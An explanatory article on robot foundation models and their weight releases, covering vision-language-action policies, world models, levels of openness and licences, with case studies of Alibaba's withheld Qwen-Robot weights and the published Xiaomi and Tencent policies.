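# Publishing the weights of robot foundation models: Chinese and American releases and the arguments for and against

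## Robot foundation models and the ways they are released

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that its developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many robots and tasks. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) describes the older practice in robotics as training a separate model for each task, each robot and sometimes each room. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the data and training code are available. To be open-source, it must also come with its code and enough information about the data, all under a permissive licence. Companies and journalists use the two terms loosely, so it is worth checking what the developer of each model published.

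Some robot foundation models, called robot policies, control a robot directly by turning observations and an instruction into movements. Others, called world models, predict how a scene will change, often by generating video.

### From camera image to movement

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Their developers started with a model that already handled images and text and trained it to produce movements. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes one such policy from the American company Physical Intelligence.

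Suppose a robot with two arms has to fold a shirt. Three cameras, one on each wrist and one at the base, take pictures. The pictures go into the model together with the written instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. A vision-language backbone of 3 billion parameters processes the images and the words. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, uses the result to output a short sequence of movements. Each arm has six joints and a gripper, so one step of movement takes 14 numbers. The sequence has 50 steps, or 700 numbers, and covers one second of motion at 50 steps a second. The robot carries out the first 25 steps, then takes new pictures and repeats the process.

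On one consumer graphics card, the whole calculation took 73 milliseconds: 14 for encoding the images, 32 for running the backbone and 27 for computing the movements. That is about a seventh of the half second between one set of camera images and the next. During that half second the robot follows its plan without new images, so if the shirt slips, the robot can't correct for it until the next set.

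The action expert works by a method called flow matching. In training, the developers take a recorded movement $A$ and blend it with random noise $\epsilon$, giving $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network learns which direction leads from the blend towards the recorded movement. When the robot is running, the model starts from 700 random numbers and takes ten small steps along the learned direction $v_\theta$, given the observation $o$:

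$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

There are usually several good ways to fold a shirt, and their average may be a bad one. Starting from noise lets the model produce one of the good ways instead of the average.

The 14 numbers mean something only for a particular embodiment, a robot body with its own joints, sensors and grippers. Black and colleagues gave every robot a list of 18 values, enough for two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso, and filled the unused places with zeros. O'Neill and colleagues warn that the same list of numbers can produce very different motions on different robots. A downloaded policy may therefore do little on an unfamiliar robot until its new owner fine-tunes it, which means training it further on data from that robot. These are usually teleoperation data, recordings of robots steered by people. Fine-tuning $\pi_0$ took 5 hours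 of data for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the most complex, in addition to the roughly 10,000 hours used for pretraining.

### RT-2, Open X-Embodiment and OpenVLA

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, introduced the term "vision-language-action model". The team divided each component of a movement into 256 levels and wrote the movement as a string of whole numbers, so that a model trained to produce words could produce movements in the same way. Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did roughly twice as well as the next best systems with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, although it learned no new physical motions from its web training. Google did not release the weights. Later in 2023, O'Neill and colleagues pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into the public Open X-Embodiment dataset, with over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot,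 and released a selection of trained models alongside it. For *OpenVLA* (2024), a team led from Stanford and Berkeley trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 970,000 recordings from that dataset and published the weights, the training code and the robot data. OpenVLA beat RT-2-X, the 55-billion-parameter version of Google's model trained on pooled data, by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. However, RT-2-X was trained on only 350,000 recordings, the two were about level on Google's own robot, and RT-2-X did better when an instruction required knowledge from the web. OpenVLA's success rates were typically below 90%, but researchers could build on it, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that numerous later works used it as their backbone.

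### What a world model adds

A world model takes the current camera image and a planned movement and generates the next frames of video. A world action model predicts both the coming scene and the robot's movements. World models can be used to make training data, since recordings of real robots are slow to collect. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes how a system called DreamGen generated videos of a robot at work and then inferred which movements would have produced them. Each video and its inferred movements became a training example.

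The value of synthetic data depends on the case. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) compared policies trained on 200 real recordings with policies trained on 100 real and 100 synthetic ones, and scored them on a physical robot. One policy averaged 0.694 over four tasks with the half-synthetic set and 0.731 with real data only. The synthetic recordings reused starting images and movements from real ones, so they saved less human labour than the even split suggests.

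World models are also used to test robot policies. Testing on real robots takes up hardware and staff time, because somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the policy acts, the world model predicts the next frames, and the policy acts again on those frames, with no robot involved. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a simpler method: the world model replayed movements each policy had already produced. Across 540 evaluations, 90 for each of six policies, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

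That figure is based on six policies and describes averages. For single attempts, *WorldLine* (2026) found that the best of the simulators it compared was right 74% of the time. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies a typical error in which the generated video shows the task completed even though the grasp failed. Its training method cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that gets into situations the old ones never reached. A good score in a world model is therefore a reason to test a policy on a robot, but it probably can't replace that test yet.

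The remaining use is planning, in which a policy proposes several sequences of movements, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best outcome. This takes extra computation for every candidate, which matters when the robot has to move again in half a second.

### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases of text and image models into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. For robot models, five levels cover most of what developers do.

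1. Report only. An outsider can read how the model works and what its makers measured, and can try to build something similar, but cannot check the measurements. RT-2 came out this way in 2023, and much of Alibaba's Qwen-Robot suite is in the same position.
2. Access for selected partners. A chosen laboratory or customer runs the model on terms that the developer sets. The team behind *OpenVLA* had early access of this kind to RT-2-X, without which it could not have made its comparison. Everyone else still has only the report.
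3. An online interface. A registered user sends images and an instruction to the developer's servers and gets movements back. The developer can watch the traffic, limit it and cut a user off. Fine-tuning is possible only if the interface offers it, and the one for RT-2-X did not. The robot also needs a dependable connection. Black and colleagues measured 13 milliseconds of extra delay over Wi-Fi to a nearby computer, and a distant server would add more.
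4. Downloadable weights. The user runs the model offline, fine-tunes it, studies its internals and can pass on altered copies, all without the developer's knowledge. *RoboDream* (2026) is an example: its team took a published 2-billion-parameter world model from Nvidia's Cosmos family and retrained it for a week on about 40,000 robot recordings, to make training data for their own policies.
5. Weights with code and data. Now an outsider can repeat the training, leave out part of the data to see what changes, or search the data for faults. OpenVLA came close to this. However, the language model and the two image encoders inside it had come from other developers with weights alone, so nobody outside could rebuild the whole thing from raw data.

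*OpenEAI-Platform* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of many of the best vision-language-action models (VLAs) publish the code for fine-tuning and running them but keep the pretraining code and datasets private. Open-source labels also need checking. The same paper presents its own robot arm and VLA as fully open-source, but its abstract promises the code and models only after the paper is accepted for publication.

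*Beyond Release* (2025) argues that what people can do with a system depends on their resources and on how usable and useful it is to them, as well as on whether the files are public. For robot models, an obvious resource that people may lack is a robot. Zhang and colleagues say that typical commercial arms cost from 7,000 to over 40,000 US dollars and cheaper ones about 1,500 to 3,000, and that their own costs about 790 to make.

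### Why size matters

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. At the common setting of two bytes per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 GB, which fits on a single 16 GB graphics card.

Allowing two bytes per parameter slightly underestimates the memory a model needs. By that calculation, OpenVLA's 7 billion parameters should take 14 GB, but *OpenVLA* reports 15. Labels such as "4B" can also lead to underestimates because they often count only the backbone. The model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) has a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an action expert of 860 million parameters, which together take nearly 10 GB. With four bits per parameter instead of sixteen, OpenVLA ran in 7 GB and succeeded about as often as before.

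RT-2's largest version, with 55 billion parameters, would need about 110 GB. Brohan and colleagues ran it on a cluster of Google's chips and queried it over the network, and it produced one to three movements a second. According to Zhang and colleagues, most VLA backbones since then have had between 2 and 4 billion parameters, partly because a robot cannot wait long for its next movement and small models run faster. Solaiman observed that the size of large generative models keeps many people from using weights they are free to download. Size is less of an obstacle with most VLAs, which are small enough for a great many people to store and run.

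The larger saving is in training. Training OpenVLA took 21,500 chip-hours on the A100, a data-centre graphics chip. By training only 1.4% of the parameters, its team could then adapt it to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on one such chip, less than a thousandth of the original computing time. The adapted model succeeded in 68.2% of attempts, against 69.7% when the team retrained all the parameters.

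### Recall and licences

A developer that offers a model through an online interface can later close an account, add a filter or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this arrangement, known as structured access, as one that lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw or correct that copy. The file works without contacting the developer, and every copy is as good as the original. If the developer deletes the download page, new users have to look elsewhere, but existing copies keep working, as do the models people have made from them. For example, *StarVLA Qwen RoboTwin inference bundle*, published by the Hugging Face user kesnick, contains six trained robot policies, five of them built on Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen models. Taking down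 the original Qwen models would not remove those policies. A developer can publish a better version, but users have to choose to switch to it.

Some developers restrict downloads, for example by requiring a form or approval. Solaiman thinks this raises a barrier but calls it unreliable as a technical control, since researchers share files within their circles. Weights can also leak, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did 12 days after its developer first offered the model through a hosted service.

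A licence can require credit to the developer, forbid commercial use or rule out particular applications, but its force depends on someone finding a breach and acting on it. A company with customers, investors and a legal department has good reason to comply, while an anonymous user, or one in a country whose courts will not hear the case, has much less. Many places have not settled how far copyright protects weights. No licence can stop a program from running, and Solaiman notes that downloading makes it easier for users to weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters. Permissive licences also bind the developer. Apache 2.0, a common one, grants its rights irrevocably to users who keep to its terms, so a later change of policy applies only to later versions.

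For each developer, the facts to establish are which files outsiders can download, since when, and under what licence, and whether those files include the training code and data. It also matters whether the published model is the one that produced the advertised results, and what people have done with the weights that an online interface would not have allowed. The last question is how large the marginal risk is, meaning the harm that publication makes possible beyond what people could already do without the model.

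## Alibaba's Qwen-Robot suite: published reports, withheld weights

On 16 June 2026 the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud company, announced three robot foundation models. Qwen-RobotManip handles objects, Qwen-RobotNav moves a robot from place to place, and Qwen-RobotWorld is a world model that generates video. *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* (Chen, 2026) presented the launch as a push to take Alibaba's AI beyond chatbots. Alibaba published a long technical report on each model, but as of August it had no plan to publish the weights of RobotManip or RobotNav. Some websites described the robot models as open, like the language models the Qwen team is known for, which anyone can download.

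### Navigation and world prediction

RobotNav adapts Qwen3-VL, a model for images and text, and has versions with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs eight waypoints, each with a position and a heading. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes how a larger language model can direct it. The larger model splits a long job into steps and chooses a task for each one, such as following directions, searching for an object or tracking a moving target. It also chooses how much of the camera history RobotNav receives, because following directions requires landmarks from many steps ago, while tracking a person depends on the last few frames. At a typical setting, the newest frame gets about 7.4 times as much of the input budget as the oldest.

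The team trained RobotNav on 15.6 million samples and reports a 76.5% success rate on VLN-CE RxR, a benchmark that tests following directions in unfamiliar buildings. That is 12.1 percentage points higher than the rate for NavFoM, an earlier navigation model.

RobotWorld starts from the current image and a sentence such as "pick up the red cup" and generates video of what happens next. Sentences work for any robot, whatever its joints, so the team could train one model on recordings from more than 20 embodiments. According to *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), the training set has 8.6 million captioned videos. The model came first on EWMBench and DreamGen Bench and third on WorldModelBench, where it beat every open-source model.

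A sentence describes a movement only coarsely, though. "Picking up the red cup" could describe both a policy that closes its gripper a centimetre too early and one that closes it on time. The team lists policy testing as a use of RobotWorld, but only after adaptation to the task, and a tester would probably need to give the model more than words.

### How RobotManip works

RobotManip is a VLA with the same general design as $\pi_0$. Its backbone is Qwen3.5-4B, and its flow matching takes four steps, compared with ten for $\pi_0$. In *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) put most of their effort into making recordings from different robots comparable. They argue that otherwise, extra data from other robots can do as much harm as good.

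The model represents every robot's state and movement as a list of 80 numbers. Each of two arms has 29 places: 7 for joint angles, 9 for the position and orientation of the gripper, 1 for how far the gripper is open, and 12 for the joints of a robotic hand. The last 22 places are spare and can hold, for example, the speed of a moving base. A one-armed Franka robot with a simple gripper fills 17 places and leaves zeros in the other 63. Each place has the same meaning on every robot, and training ignores errors in the empty places, so the model isn't trained to predict the motion of a missing arm.

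This still leaves a problem of direction. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a table and each moves a cup 5 cm to the left of the same camera's picture. Measured from the robots' own bases, one movement may be +5 and the other −5, although they look identical on camera. RobotManip therefore describes gripper movements along the camera's axes. If $R$ converts directions from the gripper's axes to the camera's, and the gripper is to turn by $\Delta R$ and shift by $\Delta t$, the model predicts

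$$\Delta R_{\text{cam}} = R\,\Delta R\,R^{-1}, \qquad \Delta t_{\text{cam}} = R\,\Delta t$$

Movements that look alike now have similar numbers, but this requires measuring where the camera is relative to the robot, both for the training data and for the robot in use. When those measurements are missing, the model uses movements relative to the robot's base instead.

One variant, RobotManip-Context, also receives a short record of what the robot has just seen and done, from which it can infer how that particular robot responds. Yuan and colleagues found that the robot tends to hesitate at the start of a task, when there is no such record yet.

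Before training, the team put all the recordings through five filters:

1. It removed sudden jumps in the signals, which can come from collisions.
2. It compared commands with the motion that followed. A command should come before the movement it causes, or at the same time, so a recording that breaks this rule probably has faulty timestamps or lost data. In one part of the public RoboMIND dataset, covering UR-type arms, 81% of recordings failed this check.
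3. It cut extreme values.
4. It calculated from the joint angles where the gripper should have been and compared that with the logged position. The purpose here was mainly to correct recordings, since different laboratories had used different conventions for the same robot.
5. It turned all the data so that "forward" pointed the same way.

Further checks compared the video with the written instruction and the arm's logged position, and removed black, blurred or frozen frames. Several vision-language models voted on doubtful cases in the instruction check.

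### Where the 38,100 hours come from

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot datasets, real and simulated | 11,420 | 30% |
| Video of human hands at work | 1,933 | 5% |
| Robot recordings synthesised from that video | 24,808 | 65% |

The synthetic recordings all come from the 1,933 hours of human video, filmed from the wearer's point of view. For each frame, the software places an imaginary gripper midway between the thumb and a point near the index and middle fingertips, and sets its opening to the distance between the two. It then erases the human arm, fills in the background, works out where a robot would have to stand to reach everything, and draws the robot into the scene. The team did this for 15 pairs of robot arms. It also slowed the human movements by a factor of about 1.7 to 4, because people move faster than robots under remote control.

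The 24,808 hours therefore represent a much smaller amount of human activity, repeated in up to 15 versions. Without the copies, the corpus has about 13,350 hours. More than 3,600 hours of the robot data also come from a simulator, which leaves about 7,800 hours from physical robots, fewer than the roughly 10,000 hours used to train $\pi_0$. If anything, this makes the results more interesting, because Alibaba recorded no robot data of its own for pretraining.

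The claim to have used only public data applies only to the 38,100 hours of manipulation data. Yuan and colleagues also trained the model on about 28 million examples of images and text, some of them proprietary, to keep it from losing what it had learned about language and objects. They then fine-tuned it on 22.9 hours of teleoperation data for one set of tests on physical robots. RobotWorld's training set includes an internal Alibaba collection of robot recordings called Qwen-Aloha.

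### Results on robots and in simulation

The result that depends least on Alibaba's own testing comes from RoboChallenge, a public leaderboard with 30 tasks on four kinds of physical robot. Alibaba's team entered RobotManip as Lira_generalist in the track where one policy per robot has to do all of that robot's tasks. It succeeded in 45% of attempts, compared with 37% for the next best entry, DM0, and 17.67% for $\pi_{0.5}$, Physical Intelligence's successor to $\pi_0$.

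RobotManip scored zero on eight of the 30 tasks, including opening a drawer, which DM0 did nine times out of ten. DM0 also did better on the UR5 arm, scoring 58.3% to RobotManip's 51.7%. Most of RobotManip's overall lead came from the two-armed ALOHA robot, where it scored 41.8% to DM0's 19.1%.

In simulation, Yuan and colleagues mainly tested conditions that differ from the training data. The figures below are success rates in per cent. The $\pi_{0.5}$ figure for new robots is from the better of its two control modes.

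| Benchmark | What is unfamiliar | RobotManip | RobotManip-Context | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Camera, lighting, layout, robot position and more | 89.0 | 91.4 | 84.4 |
| RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, hard | Background, light, clutter and table height together | 62.6 | 69.4 | 47.9 |
| RoboCasa365 | Kitchen tasks, some absent from training | 35.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| EBench | Backgrounds, objects and instructions | 45.6 | 43.6 | 27.1 |
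| RoboTwin-IF | Wording of instructions | 72.2 | 72.0 | 49.6 |
| RoboTwin-XE | Robots absent from fine-tuning | 23.9 | not given | 9.2 |

RobotManip leads in every row. Alibaba Cloud's own summary, *Qwen-RobotManip*, lists highlights from both variants, so no single model achieved all of them. The team designed the last two benchmarks itself. On RoboCasa365, the nearest rival was a different model, RLDX-1, at 33.2%. RobotManip's 23.9% success rate on new robots is still low. It succeeded 42.9% of the time on an arm that resembled the training robot and 5.9% of the time on the Franka, which has a different build.

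Somebody who downloads a policy usually has a particular robot and a small number of recordings. The test closest to that situation used an ARX robot and 130 recordings across five tasks. RobotManip completed 37.5% of the steps in a task with blocks and a drawer, against 25% for $\pi_{0.5}$, and 56.7% against 53.3% in a task with fruit. Neither model inserted a screw in ten attempts. RobotManip's lead was larger on the ALOHA robot, where it succeeded in 88.6% of attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 42.9% after fine-tuning on the 22.9 hours of data. None of these numbers is precise, because each task was attempted only five or ten times.

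### What standard benchmarks miss

Yuan and colleagues also trained a version of RobotManip without the robot pretraining, starting from the Qwen backbone and using only each benchmark's own training data. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks, this version scored 98.2%, compared with 99.1% for the pretrained model and 97.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$, which was also pretrained. On the harder setting of RoboTwin, another common benchmark, the version without pretraining scored 88.4%, compared with 92.5% for the pretrained model and 76.8% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

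Pretraining made a much larger difference when the team fine-tuned the models on plain scenes only, then varied the background, lighting, clutter and table height all at once. The version without pretraining fell to 22.6%, while the full model scored 62.6%. The 38,100 hours of pretraining therefore added about 1 point on LIBERO, 4 on RoboTwin and 40 on the test with unfamiliar scenes. The gains on LIBERO and RoboTwin were probably small because those benchmarks draw their training and test scenes from the same source, so a model can do well by memorising patterns.

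This seems to me-too true of the wider field, since Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same thing.

People choosing which weights to download therefore can't rely much on a high LIBERO score to predict how well a policy will work on a new robot in a new room. The surest way to find out is to run the policy in that setting, which requires the weights.

### Which explanations the team tested

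Yuan and colleagues ran several ablations at a smaller scale than the final model. An ablation removes one component of a system to measure what changes.

The best supported claim is that the shared movement format helps. The team trained models on between 1% and 100% of the data. With the 80-place format, prediction errors on unfamiliar tasks fell steadily as the data grew, while without it the errors for gripper movements were higher and erratic. The camera's axes mattered most when the model controlled the gripper's position directly. In that case, the success rate in the hard unfamiliar scenes was 56.6% with them and 33.0% without. A physical ARX robot was also tested on four tasks for which it had no recordings. It succeeded in 55% of attempts with the full format and 12.5% without the camera's axes.

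The synthetic recordings made a smaller difference. Adding them to robot data raised success in the hard unfamiliar scenes from 54.7% to 58.7%, while adding the original human video raised it to 55.0%. On LIBERO-Plus, the original video accounted for most of the gain. The synthetic recordings' contribution was modest for data that make up two thirds of the hours. Leaving out the images and text had a larger effect, lowering success in the same hard scenes by about 8 points.

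The team did not run ablations to test its other explanations. It did not compare models trained with and without the five filters, and it switched the filters off for fine-tuning, so it is hard to say how much they contribute. It credits the strong two-armed results to two-armed recordings and synthetic data, but did not test the effect of removing either. RobotManip also tends to try again after dropping an object. Yuan and colleagues hypothesise that it learned this from recordings in which people failed and corrected themselves, while Alibaba Cloud states as fact that the behaviour emerges from pretraining at scale.

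### What Alibaba released

The reports are public, and those on RobotManip and RobotNav link to pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the introductory text there, the Qwen team wrote that there was "currently no plan to release the model weights" of either model, as quoted in *Qwen-RobotManip* (2026), notes that an outside reader published on 9 August. According to the same notes, the RobotManip page held only documentation, with no code or data.

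This is second-hand evidence, and the notes contain mistakes. Their author writes that the team ran no ablation of the synthetic data and no experiments with different amounts of data, but it ran both. Still, misreading a 44-page report is easier than miscopying one sentence, so the quotation is probably accurate.

The GitHub statement conflicts with the technical report, where Yuan and colleagues write that they "release both" variants of RobotManip so that users can choose between a quick start and better adaptation. Alibaba may have intended to publish the weights in June and changed its mind, or the line may be left over from a draft. The GitHub statement is more specific and deals directly with weights. No release seems to have followed by early October, although the word "currently" in that statement allows for a later one.

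The quoted sentence does not mention RobotWorld. The RobotWorld report links to a blog post but not to a code page, and there is no clear evidence that Alibaba has published the model's weights or ruled out doing so. For practical purposes, all three models belong at the "report only" level of release.

Some accounts give the impression that the suite is open. *AI Model Release Tracker* calls it open-source and its models publicly released. The headline of The Context's *Qwen Ships a Robot Foundation Model Suite* (2026) ties the launch to Qwen's "Open LLM Playbook", meaning its practice of publishing weights and letting others build on them. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Qwen robot series with three foundation models for embodied AI* (2026) is more careful and uses "fully open-source data" to describe what went into RobotManip. A quick reader could easily take that phrase, along with a GitHub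 link and the Qwen name, as a sign that the model was open.

### Why Alibaba may have kept the weights

The quoted sentence gives no reason, and Alibaba Cloud mentions neither weights nor a licence. Any explanation is therefore inference.

Alibaba seems unlikely to have a general policy against publishing models that control machines. TechNode (2026) reported that in September the Qwen team released the weights, code and some demonstration data for Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B, a model that plans a vehicle's movements, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It uses the same Qwen3.5-4B backbone as RobotManip. Releasing a driving model would be odd if Alibaba were worried about physical harm from downloadable models, though the company may judge the risks of driving and robot models differently.

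Commercial value is a more plausible reason. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and in the team's own tests RobotManip ran on a remote server and sent movements to the robot over Wi-Fi. To hide the delay, the server computed the next sequence of movements while the robot carried out the current one. Alibaba could sell access to a model it already runs this way, and free weights would undercut that service. It seems to have been similarly cautious with another Qwen model. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* reports that the new model's licence, unlike the previous version's, forbids commercial resale without a separate agreement. The weights of Qwen Image 2.1 can still be downloaded, however, so Alibaba can protect a business without withholding them.

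The training data could also be an obstacle. RobotManip draws on nine robot datasets and three collections of human video, and research datasets often restrict commercial use or derived works. A legal department might let a team publish results from such a mixture but hesitate to release the weights. Or the team may not have wanted to support outside users of a model that needs careful camera calibration. No public evidence shows which of these reasons applied.

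### Public data and private weights

Alibaba built its model using robot data that many laboratories had recorded and released for others to build on. The model beats $\pi_{0.5}$ on most tests, but Alibaba has not released the weights. Criticism of this decision has some merit, though less than the phrase "trained only on public data" suggests, because Alibaba also used proprietary images and text. Publishing a dataset also doesn't normally oblige its users to publish what they make from it.

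The counterargument is that Alibaba gave back a useful method. Yuan and colleagues describe the movement format, the filters, the conversion of human video and the proportions of the training mixture in enough detail for others to borrow them. The *Qwen-RobotManip* notes, for example, describe a plan to try the first three filters on 229 hours of recordings from small hobby robots. The finding that 81% of one public dataset failed a basic check is valuable to everyone who uses that dataset, whether or not they use RobotManip.

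I think the reply succeeds as far as ideas go and fails on two other counts.

Somebody with a robot and 130 recordings can fine-tune a published model such as OpenVLA in a tiny fraction of the computing time that pretraining takes. With only a description of the pretraining, they would first have to gather the datasets, regenerate the synthetic recordings and pay for the whole training run.

Outsiders also can't check the results for themselves. The RoboChallenge score offers some reassurance, but the claims about unfamiliar scenes, new instructions and new robots come from Alibaba's own tests. Yuan and colleagues had a copy of $\pi_{0.5}$, so they could fine-tune it and RobotManip on the same recordings and compare the two on their own robots. Physical Intelligence cannot run the same comparison without RobotManip's weights.

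## Xiaomi, Tencent and OpenBMB: Chinese developers that publish robot weights

Unlike Alibaba, other Chinese developers published the weights of their robot policies in 2026, so outsiders can run them on their own robots. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, released a policy in February. Tencent, which runs WeChat, followed in June with weights, code and part of its training data. OpenBMB, the open-source community behind the small MiniCPM language models, has published a policy that takes up only 3.5 GB.

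### Xiaomi-Robotics-0

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo et al., 2026) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model with 4.7 billion parameters. Its backbone is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, one of the general-purpose models that Alibaba publishes. A second network, with 16 layers, uses five steps of flow matching to turn the backbone's output into movements.

Xiaomi first trained the backbone to propose several sequences of movements for each situation and to score them. Training corrected only the proposal closest to the robot's recorded movements, so the others could represent different ways of doing the task. Xiaomi then froze the backbone and trained the movement network on top of it. The robot data came from public datasets and from Xiaomi's own teleoperation recordings, which consist of 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels.

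The first stage also trained the backbone on images and text. Without this data, the model scored zero on all ten tests of general image understanding and reasoning. With it, the model scored 40.8 on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes, compared with 40.0 for the original Qwen model. But its score on questions about charts fell from 76.8 to 59.2.

The most distinctive part of the work deals with delay. One calculation takes 80 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and produces 30 movements, enough for one second. A robot that stops to wait for each new plan moves in jerks. Xiaomi's robot keeps moving during the calculation, which works roughly like this:

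1. The robot carries out, say, the first 20 movements of its plan, then takes new pictures and starts computing the next plan.
2. The calculation will last about two and a half movements, so the robot commits to movements 21 to 23 of the old plan and carries them out in the meantime.
3. The model receives those three movements along with the pictures, as the fixed beginning of the new plan, and fills in the rest.
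4. When the new plan is ready, the robot skips the three movements it has already made and continues from the fourth.

The old and new plans now join smoothly, but the network can learn to make too little use of the pictures. Successive movements are usually similar, so it can do fairly well in training by copying the movements it has received. This happened with an earlier version of the method. When the robot accidentally gripped several layers of a towel at once, it kept flinging the towel even though that could not flatten it.

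Cai and colleagues changed which information the model can use to predict each movement. It can use the committed movements to predict the first new ones, which keeps the join smooth, but it has to predict later ones without them and so relies more on the pictures and the instruction. The researchers also gave extra weight during training to examples where the model's predictions were far off. They varied the number of committed movements from none to six during training, so the method should cope with delays of up to about a fifth of a second on slower hardware.

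In two half-hour runs, the finished model folded 1.2 towels a minute, compared with about one each for $\pi_{0.5}$, the earlier method, and a version that stops moving while it computes. The new method also sorted the most Lego bricks per minute, but it put a slightly smaller share of them in the right bins than the versions that stop. A robot that moves while computing reacts a little late, and a badly gripped brick can shoot out of the gripper.

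These tests are more informative than the model's 98.7% on LIBERO, because Alibaba's model scored nearly as high on that benchmark without any robot pretraining. On CALVIN, where a model attempts five simulated tasks in a row, Xiaomi's model completed an average of 4.75 in a setting that was not in its training data, compared with 4.53 for the best earlier method.

Xiaomi published the pretrained model and versions adapted to particular robots or benchmarks, with the code for running them. Other laboratories can therefore repeat the comparison with $\pi_{0.5}$ on their own robots, which they cannot do with RobotManip. They still cannot repeat Xiaomi's training.

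### Tencent's handheld grippers

Teleoperation is slow, and the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes a different way to collect data, called the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). People put their fingers into a pair of grippers and do the task themselves, with no robot present. Cameras near the grippers and on the person's head record what a robot would see, and sensors in the gripper joints record how far the jaws are open.

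The position of each gripper also has to be known precisely. Earlier UMI devices estimated it from their own cameras, which can lose track when the view has few recognisable features. Tencent built a cage of motion-capture cameras around the workplace that locates the grippers to within a millimetre. But people have to come to the cage, so although Tencent can bring in laundry and crockery, it can't easily record in hundreds of real kitchens.

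The company collected more than 10,000 hours of data this way, covering 70 tasks in over a million short recordings. Laundry accounts for 28.5% of the recordings and kitchen work for 19.2%. Tencent used only this data for robot pretraining.

Recordings without a robot contain no joint angles, so the model cannot learn to predict them. It predicts where each gripper should go relative to where it is now, using 10 numbers per arm: three for position, six for orientation and one for the jaws. The robot's software then works out the target in the room:

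$$T_{\text{target}} = T_{\text{now}}\,T_{\text{predicted}}$$

Here $T_{\text{now}}$ is the gripper's present position and orientation, and $T_{\text{predicted}}$ is the movement the model predicts. If the model predicts a movement of 3 cm forward, a gripper pointing east moves 3 cm east and one pointing north moves 3 cm north. Ordinary robot software then calculates the joint angles that will put the gripper there. This calculation differs for every robot but needs no training. On a humanoid, a fixed rule also positions the head and torso.

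Tencent tested this on two robots with no teleoperation data from either. A JAKA K1 learned to put a small hair tie into a compartment from 300 handheld recordings, which took 1.2 hours to make. An Astribot S1 humanoid learned to clear paper cups from 200 recordings, or 1.5 hours. On both tasks, Tencent's model did markedly better than $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on the same recordings. This is good evidence that the pretraining helped, though it comes from only one task on each robot. The weekly newsletter topicqueue, in *Tencent and Qwen Trained Robot Policies Without Teleoperation*, sensibly asks whether the transfer will work on other people's robots.

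Tencent's highest success rates on physical robots came from a later stage that used teleoperation, so the phrase "without teleoperation" in that headline also needs qualifying. An operator watched the robot work, stopped it when it made a mistake, returned it to an earlier point and steered it through the right movements. Each intervention produced a bad and a good continuation from the same starting point. Training pushed the model towards the good one and away from the bad one, and penalised it for drifting too far from its previous version.

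After three rounds, the robot inserted a USB plug in 98% of attempts. A method that learned only from the corrections reached 86%, and the method used for Physical Intelligence's $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, which learned less directly from both continuations, reached 95%. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with 100 attempts per run.

In simulation, the model scored 90.9% on the easier setting of RoboTwin and 90.1% on the harder one. In versions of the model without memory of earlier camera frames, leaving out all 10,000 hours of handheld recordings lowered scores on both settings by only 0.7 points. Tencent attributes the small effect to the gap between real recordings and simulated scenes, and says the recordings helped more on physical robots, especially at delicate moments such as gripping a zip.

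### What Tencent's pages confirm

News outlets reported that Tencent had released Apache-2.0 weights, training code and 2,163 hours of data. Tencent's own pages confirm most of this. The pretrained model's download page, *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA-UMI*, lists the Apache 2.0 licence and includes a fine-tuning script. The model has about 5 billion parameters, so it needs around 10 GB of memory. The dataset page, *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA-Data*, lists 2,163 hours, which it describes as about 20% of the full collection.

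The data, however, are licensed under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use as long as the user credits Tencent, so topicqueue's description of a "full stack under Apache-2.0" is slightly wrong. The published data leave out depth images and fingertip force readings, although Tencent's equipment can record both. Tencent used force readings to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid to pick the lighter of two boxes, and an outsider could not reproduce that from the published data alone.

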